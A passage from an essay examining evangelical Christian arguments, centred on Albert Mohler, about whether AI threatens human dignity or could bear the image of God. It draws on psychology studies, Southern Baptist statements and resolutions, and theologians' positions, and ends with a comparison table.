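The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin asked whether news of AI changes what people think is essential to being human. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they listed 20 attributes. AI seemed to share ten of them, such as using logic and language, and the other ten seemed distinctively human, such as being moral, being spiritual and feeling love. A survey of 200 people confirmed the division. In the main test, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

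Participants who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than other participants did. They did not rate logic or language as less essential. Santoro and Monin report the same pattern across four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in their summary for SPSP, a society of social psychologists. Neither account gives the size of the shift.

This is close to the opposite of what Mohler fears. People reminded of clever machines placed more weight on morality and spirituality, which are near the top of his list. Mohler may even be an example of the effect, since by 2024 he had stopped relying on analysis to set humans apart. But participants were rating attributes, not the worth of people, and someone who thinks love or humour essential to being human might think less of a person who lacks it. The participants also took part before ChatGPT became widely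 known, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people will become inured to news about clever machines.

Kim and McGill's findings in *AI-induced dehumanization* (2024) are much more favourable to Mohler. They ran five main studies and three supplementary ones, and found that people think less of other humans when AI seems to have social and emotional abilities. They propose that people credit such an AI with a partly human mind and start to group it with humans. Because people still rate its mind below a person's, the grouping lowers their estimate of humans.

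This affected how participants thought workers should be treated. According to LSE's summary of one study, people who saw robots display emotional behaviour such as dancing were more willing to support replacing employees' meals with shakes or housing them in capsule dormitories. In another, people who encountered emotionally intelligent AI were less likely to avoid companies known for mistreating staff. The *Methodological Details Appendix* reports a supplementary study whose result very nearly matches Mohler's prediction. Emotional AI increased "mechanistic" dehumanization, the tendency to see people as resembling objects or machines, but not the tendency to see them as animals.

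This evidence supports only part of Mohler's account. Kim and McGill found that the effect weakened when an AI seemed to have only high cognitive ability, because people attributed less of a mind to it. So the danger lies more in machines that appear to feel than in the word "intelligence", which Mohler discusses more. They also found that robots with extreme, plainly non-human abilities made people see other humans as more human. This gives some support to his advice to distinguish clearly between humans and machines, although nobody in these studies was taught a doctrine.

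The preregistered survey *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that the effect is common. Its 975 participants rated 26 entities, and on average they judged ChatGPT to be about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. People who think that have little reason to group a chatbot with humans. But participants also judged a self-driving Tesla to be as morally responsible for harm as a chimpanzee, so they did not see every AI as a mere object.

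Job losses may also harm people's regard for each other in a way that doesn't require anyone to mistake a person for a machine. Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by the psychologist Adam Waytz and colleagues in which people who imagined losing their job to a robot became more likely to say that immigrant workers should be the first to lose theirs. Waytz and his colleagues attribute this to a belief that one group's gain must be another's loss.

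The evidence is therefore mixed. Reading about AI can make people value human traits more in the abstract, while watching it imitate emotion can make them care less about how workers live. The same person could show both effects. These are mostly short-term effects on ratings and choices, so they cannot establish that years of living with AI will change what a society believes about human beings.

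### Why Mohler does not expect extinction

Mohler told CBN that AI was "a truly frightening prospect" and that people were "setting something loose in the lab". Yet in June 2023, in *Well, Are Humans Facing the Threat of Extinction by Artificial Intelligence* (Mohler, 2023), he said flatly that an AI disaster will not end the human race. He bases this on God's sovereignty over history, which he says will unfold as God decrees and has revealed in Scripture, and not on what the technology can do. He doesn't spell out why this rules out extinction, but Christians like him expect Christ to return to an earth that still has people on it (1 Thessalonians 4:17), which couldn't happen if humans were already extinct.

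The same reasoning does not show that human dignity is safe. God has promised that history will reach its appointed end, but he has not promised that people will treat each other well before then, and the Bible's first murderer is Adam's first son. When Mohler spoke to Decision about an existential threat, he meant a transhumanist society that displaces workers and escapes government control. In that sense, humanity survives but loses its understanding of what it is.

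Reformed Christians generally hold that God decrees what happens and that people remain responsible for what they do. Mohler applies both beliefs to the people who build AI, so God's sovereignty does not excuse them. He compares the AI leaders who signed the extinction statement to children who tell the adults in charge of a playground that they have started something they can't stop. The adults should step in with rules and authority. He finds it disingenuous that the same leaders planned to keep building because a rival firm might get there first.

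Mohler is less persuasive when he compares their warning to earlier fears of a population explosion and many current claims about climate change, because a failed prediction about birth rates isn't evidence about AI. His theology also allows for more alarm than his headline, "No, AI Will Not Lead to Our Extinction", suggests. He accepts that people can do "vast damage" to the planet and to themselves, and his argument doesn't rule out a catastrophe that kills billions but leaves survivors. For a government deciding how strictly to regulate AI, that possibility would justify most of the same precautions as the risk of extinction.

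## How other evangelicals make the case

Many American evangelicals agree with Mohler that no machine can bear the image of God. They disagree about what makes humans image-bearers, and therefore about what it would mean if a machine could one day do everything a person can.

### The 2019 statement and the Alabama resolution

On April 11, 2019, four years before Mohler's June 2023 episode, the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles*. Each of its twelve articles has an affirmation and a denial. Jason Thacker, then the commission's creative director, led the project, and nearly 70 evangelical pastors, scholars and other leaders signed the statement, as Strode reported in *ERLC's AI statement voices hope, concern* (2019). Mohler is not among the signers listed by Strode, the ERLC or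 Christianity Today's *The Gospel of AI* (2019), but all three lists are partial, so it is unclear whether he signed.

In article 1 the signers affirm that God made each human being in his image, with "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency". They deny that anyone should credit technology with human worth or moral agency, or use it to usurp the dominion that God entrusted to humanity alone. In article 3 they deny that people can hand over their moral responsibility to any AI, present or future, and say that God will judge only humanity, both for its own actions and for those of its tools. In article 12 they deny that AI will ever be "coequal" in worth with image-bearers.

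The signers do not say what the image consists of. They come close to the status view, since they say every person has equal worth, but they also say every person has moral agency, which a newborn does not yet have in any ordinary sense. Their denial about machines is also partly a claim about ability. Religion News Service's *Evangelicals raise spiritual questions about artificial intelligence* quotes the statement as calling technology "incapable of possessing the capacity for moral agency or responsibility", but the signers offer no test that would show this. The ERLC's own explainer describes a self-driving car as a type of "artificial moral agent", though it seems to use an engineers' term for a machine whose choices have moral consequences.

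Given the word "coequal," a signer could consistently hold that a machine capable of suffering had some lesser worth. Tripp Parker, an Amazon manager who reviewed and signed the statement, told Christianity Today that it was somewhat "anemic" about how sin affects AI development. Mohler says much more about that, since he traces nearly all of AI's harms to sin.

Southern Baptists have since passed resolutions on AI. Messengers, the delegates churches send, adopted one at the national convention in New Orleans in June 2023. Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* quotes the resolution's claim that AI challenges "society's false assumptions about what it means to be human".

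More recently, messengers to Alabama's state convention in Trussville adopted four resolutions on November 17 and 18, 2026, including one on AI, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). *'No machine bears the image of God'* (Yaffee, 2026) quotes the AI resolution at length. The resolution says God created every human being in his image and "thus" gave each person a dignity, worth and moral responsibility that no machine can possess. The word "thus" makes the image the source of moral responsibility, as Mohler does. The messengers define AI as any machine-based system that generates content, predictions or decisions, "by whatever name it may be called". This definition sets no upper limit on AI's abilities, so the resolution's denial would also cover a machine that matched every human ability. The messengers also ask elected leaders to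 make sure that AI does not develop faster than people can understand, test and govern it.

### Thacker's status view

Thacker, who now teaches at Boyce College, the undergraduate school of Mohler's seminary, has since made an argument that the 2019 statement lacks. In *Defining Humanity Down*, he objects to the capacity, relational and task views because each bases a person's worth on something the person does. Some people never become able to reason, and others lose the ability. He accepts that reason, relationships and stewardship are implications of the image and that most people show them to some degree. But he argues that the image itself is a status God gives to every biological human being, and that nothing can alter it.

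Thacker borrows a warning from the theologian Ryan Peterson against defining the image as a list of differences between humans and other creatures. Mohler's comparisons with the tiger and the dog come close to doing this. Thacker also mentions an attempt to rescue the capacity view with what the philosopher John Rawls called a "range property", which everyone above a minimum has equally, however much their abilities differ. That would include people who reason poorly but still leave out those who cannot reason at all. Thacker prefers the approach of Robert Spaemann, a Catholic philosopher, who held that nothing develops into a person, that an infant is already one, and that the only test of personhood is biological membership of the human race.

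By Thacker's argument, a machine that matched every human ability would still not bear the image, and human worth would be unaffected. But he also makes several claims that this argument for human dignity doesn't need. He writes that only narrow AI, built for specific tasks, has ever existed, a claim that today's general-purpose models have made untenable. He thinks human-level AI is probably impossible because humans are spiritual as well as material. In Radical's *Why Christians Should Care about Artificial Intelligence*, he adds that humans will probably always have the superior intellect.

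### Moore and the case of Aiden

Thacker's biological test is easy to apply to a chatbot, but Russell Moore devised a harder case when he taught ethics at Mohler's seminary. Moore published a version in 2007 as a blog post about church membership for robots in 2088, according to *Can Robots go to Heaven?* (Matalon, 2021). He retells it in his 2025 Christianity Today essay, *An Image of God for an Era of AI*.

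In the story, a little boy called Aiden attends a church's summer programme. He asks the pastor, Joshua, how to become a Christian, and says he wants to repent, trust in Jesus and reach heaven. But Aiden has a body manufactured from cloned human parts and a generative AI mind. Moore's students had to advise Joshua in their final exam. Moore was less interested in their answers than in how they applied the Bible to a question for which they had no ready slogan.

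Moore, who was the ERLC's president when it released the 2019 statement, does not answer the question in his essay. He argues that Christians are unprepared for Aiden because they keep looking for the "part" of a person that bears the image. He rules out moral accountability because the Bible describes other accountable beings, citing 1 Corinthians 6:3, where Paul says that believers will judge angels. By that verse, the 2019 statement's claim that only humanity will be judged is too broad, unless the signers were comparing people only with their tools. Moore also rules out reason, since the serpent in Eden was cunning, and he doubts that the image lies in the ability to form relationships, because people now fall in love with chatbots. This last objection is weak, since a person's attachment to a chatbot does not show that the chatbot can relate to anyone.

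Moore instead starts from Christ, whom Paul calls the image of the invisible God. He argues that the New Testament defines the image as a "who", not a "what" or a "how". He cites Hebrews 2:14-15, where Christ shares in flesh and blood to free people from the power of death. Moore does not mention the next verse, which says that Christ helps Abraham's offspring and not angels. With that verse, he could explain why angels might lack the image even though they reason and answer to God. Mohler's lists of abilities cannot explain this. But starting from Christ does not settle who else bears the image. If everyone who shares Christ's human nature does, Moore's account is close to Thacker's.

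Moore leaves Aiden's case open and the others do not discuss it, so their answers here are inferences. The signers of the 2019 statement would probably say that Aiden's mind is technology, so he is not a moral agent and has nothing to repent of. The Alabama messengers would probably also treat him as a machine-based system. Thacker would have to decide whether Aiden is biologically human. An ordinary human clone would surely qualify, but an assembled body with an artificial mind is a much harder case. The answer would not depend on how clever or sincere Aiden seemed. Moore would similarly have to decide whether Aiden shares the flesh and blood that Christ took on.

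Mohler's answer about Aiden is less obvious than his refusal to call Claude a "child of God" suggests. Aiden claims to know right from wrong and wants to worship God, which are the marks Mohler listed in 2024. Mohler could call this imitation, but he would need a reason beyond Aiden's own words. It would be more consistent for him to ask whether Aiden belongs to the kind of creature that God made to know him. Even if that were settled, Joshua, as a Baptist pastor, would still have to judge whether Aiden's profession of faith was genuine, because Baptists do not baptise people just for bearing the image.

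### The "humanity of the gaps"

A Gospel Coalition article, adapted from the evangelical network's September 2026 book *The AI Apocalypse*, warns Christians against a "humanity of the gaps". The phrase comes from an older criticism of theologians who looked for God in whatever science could not yet explain, and so had to retreat as science advanced. The article argues that Christians do something similar when they say AI will never be creative or win at the board game Go, and then see it happen. If they define humanity by what machines cannot yet do, it argues, their idea of what it means to be human depends on what machines can do.

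This warning applies to much of Mohler's June 2023 list, such as analysis and the ability to form concepts. It applies much less to his 2024 list of moral knowledge, the knowledge of God and worship. Mohler had already named all three in his 2009 sermon, when he was comparing people with animals, so their absence in chatbots was not his reason for choosing them. He would make the error only if he treated a machine's failure to worship as his evidence that it lacks the image of God.

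The article bases its own case on the whole biblical story, not on the image of God alone. At creation, God relates to Adam before giving him work, so AI could take over the work without replacing the relationship. The fall shows that people are accountable. A person has one body and one life, so every choice involves some loss, whereas developers can retrain a model that behaves badly. In the incarnation, Christ shares human suffering. The article calls this a mutual relationship and contrasts it with a merely reciprocal one, in which a chatbot answers words with words. Unlike Moore's objection, this distinction explains what a romance with a chatbot lacks.

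But the article also ends with things that AI cannot do, such as kneel, repent and sacrifice. Some of its contrasts depend on how chatbots currently work. A robot with only one body and memories that nobody could copy or restore would have something to lose. Aiden might already meet that description, since his body is made of human flesh. The article's own warning therefore partly applies to it, although the gap it relies on should take longer to close.

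### AI as part of the human calling

Derek Schuurman, a computer scientist at Calvin University, a Reformed school, takes a more positive view of building AI. Gordon College's *Can AI Chatbots Reflect the Image of God?* (2024) reports on a November 2024 talk in which he interpreted the opening of Genesis as giving humans a "cultural mandate" to develop the possibilities in creation responsibly. He counts neural networks among the possibilities hidden there from the beginning. He has worked on a chatbot that answers in the voice of the Christian writer C. S. Lewis.

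Mohler uses the Tower of Babel to warn about technology, while Schuurman uses the example of gold, which the Israelites made into an idol but also used to decorate the Holy of Holies. Schuurman still wants governments to regulate AI, and fears that future generations may be unable to tell fact from fiction.

Schuurman agrees with Mohler that AI can never be in the image of God, and bases this on the order of creation. His account of the mandate suggests another argument, which he does not make. If building AI is part of the work God gave to humans, then AI is a product of that work and was not itself commissioned to do it. This would be true even of a machine that matched every human ability. But Genesis 1:28 also tells people to multiply, and their children bear the image. Schuurman would need to add that children belong to the human kind and machines do not. Aiden is again the hard case,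 because he is partly a product of engineering and partly human tissue.

Christ Over All's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* raises the related question of what it would mean for AI to be made in "the image of the image of God". It answers that people can make something that resembles them, but that AI will never have "a reasonable and immortal soul", a phrase that echoes the 1689 Baptist confession.

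### The case for leaving consciousness open

John Pittard, an associate professor of philosophy of religion at Yale Divinity School, thinks Christians should not rule out conscious machines. If God hid neural networks among the possibilities of creation, he might have hidden conscious machines there too. Pittard wrote the essay "Artificial General Intelligence: Moral Standing and Attenuated Relationality". He does not call himself an evangelical on his website, which covers his academic work and family, and the interviewer who discussed the essay with him for We Over Me does not call him one either. He is therefore better described as a participant in the wider Christian debate than as an evangelical dissenter.

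Pittard told the interviewer that God may have good reasons for making a world in which consciousness can arise in machines, but he does not claim that machines are conscious or will become so. Ramsey's *How do you baptize a bot* quotes an earlier essay in which Pittard writes that there is "no firm basis" for deciding whether an AI has what it takes to be sentient. In the same essay, he calls consciousness a mystery from a strictly scientific perspective, though one that theists have their own ways of explaining. One way to reconstruct his reasoning is that if theists say brains produce experience because God arranged it that way, they cannot tell just by examining a machine's parts that God has not arranged the same for the machine.

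Pittard warns that people who give moral standing to machines that feel nothing get used to false relationships, while people who treat conscious machines as mere tools may be discriminating against them. The interviewer considers the first risk far greater, and mentions a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after falling in love with a chatbot. That danger is real, but the interviewer dismisses the second risk by assuming that machines will never be conscious, which is the point in dispute. Ramsey, a former Baptist minister who worked at Amazon, replies that the word "artificial" should end the discussion, but the word only describes how something was made, not whether it can feel.

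Pittard's openness also has some evangelical support. In *Digital Souls*, Hoskins (2016) told readers of the Christian Research Journal, an evangelical magazine, that they were free to disagree about whether computers could be conscious. He thinks the answer depends on their view of the soul. Christians who believe consciousness arises from the physical brain have little reason to deny that a suitable computer could be conscious, though Hoskins considers this view of consciousness closer to heterodox than orthodox. Those who believe consciousness belongs to a separate soul have more reason to doubt that a computer could be conscious.

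Hoskins also gives these Christians a reply to Alan Turing's comparison between building machines and having children. Some believe that children inherit their souls from their parents along with their bodies, a view called traducianism. They can answer that a computer has no parents to inherit a soul from. But Aiden's cloned tissue came from a person, so even traducianism does not settle his case.

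The same magazine later published a much firmer view. In *Consciousness, AI, and the Imago Dei*, Loftin (2024) ties the image of God closely to a mind that can understand, and so argues that attributing literal consciousness to AI demeans that image. He relies on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols and produces answers that seem to come from a native speaker, without understanding any of them. Loftin concludes that running a program can't produce understanding, however good its answers are. On this view, Joshua would need to know whether Aiden understands his own prayer.

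Searle's argument, however, applies only to programs. He accepted that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think. Such a machine would have a claim to the image on Loftin's account but not on Thacker's. Pittard's argument is therefore a bigger problem for Loftin's position than for Thacker's, because Thacker could accept that a machine was conscious and still deny that it bore the image.

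The table compares these positions. Some entries in the last column are inferences from what each author says about the image.

| Position | What makes humans image-bearers | If a machine matched every human ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mohler | God's act in creating them, with moral knowledge and worship as marks | It would still lack the image |
| 2019 statement | God's act, which gives everyone equal worth and moral agency | It would never have coequal worth |
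| Alabama resolution | God's act, which gives everyone dignity and moral responsibility | It would still lack the image |
| Thacker | A status God gives to every biological human | Human worth would not change |
| Moore, in Christianity Today | Defined through Christ, who took on flesh and blood | Its abilities would not settle the question |
| The Gospel Coalition | No single capacity; the whole biblical story shows what humans are | It would still need a life to lose and a share in suffering |
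| Schuurman, at Gordon College | Their place in the order of creation | It would be a human achievement, not an image-bearer |
| Loftin | Closely tied to a mind that understands | Its performance would not prove understanding |
| Pittard | Not the subject of his argument | It might be conscious and have moral standing |
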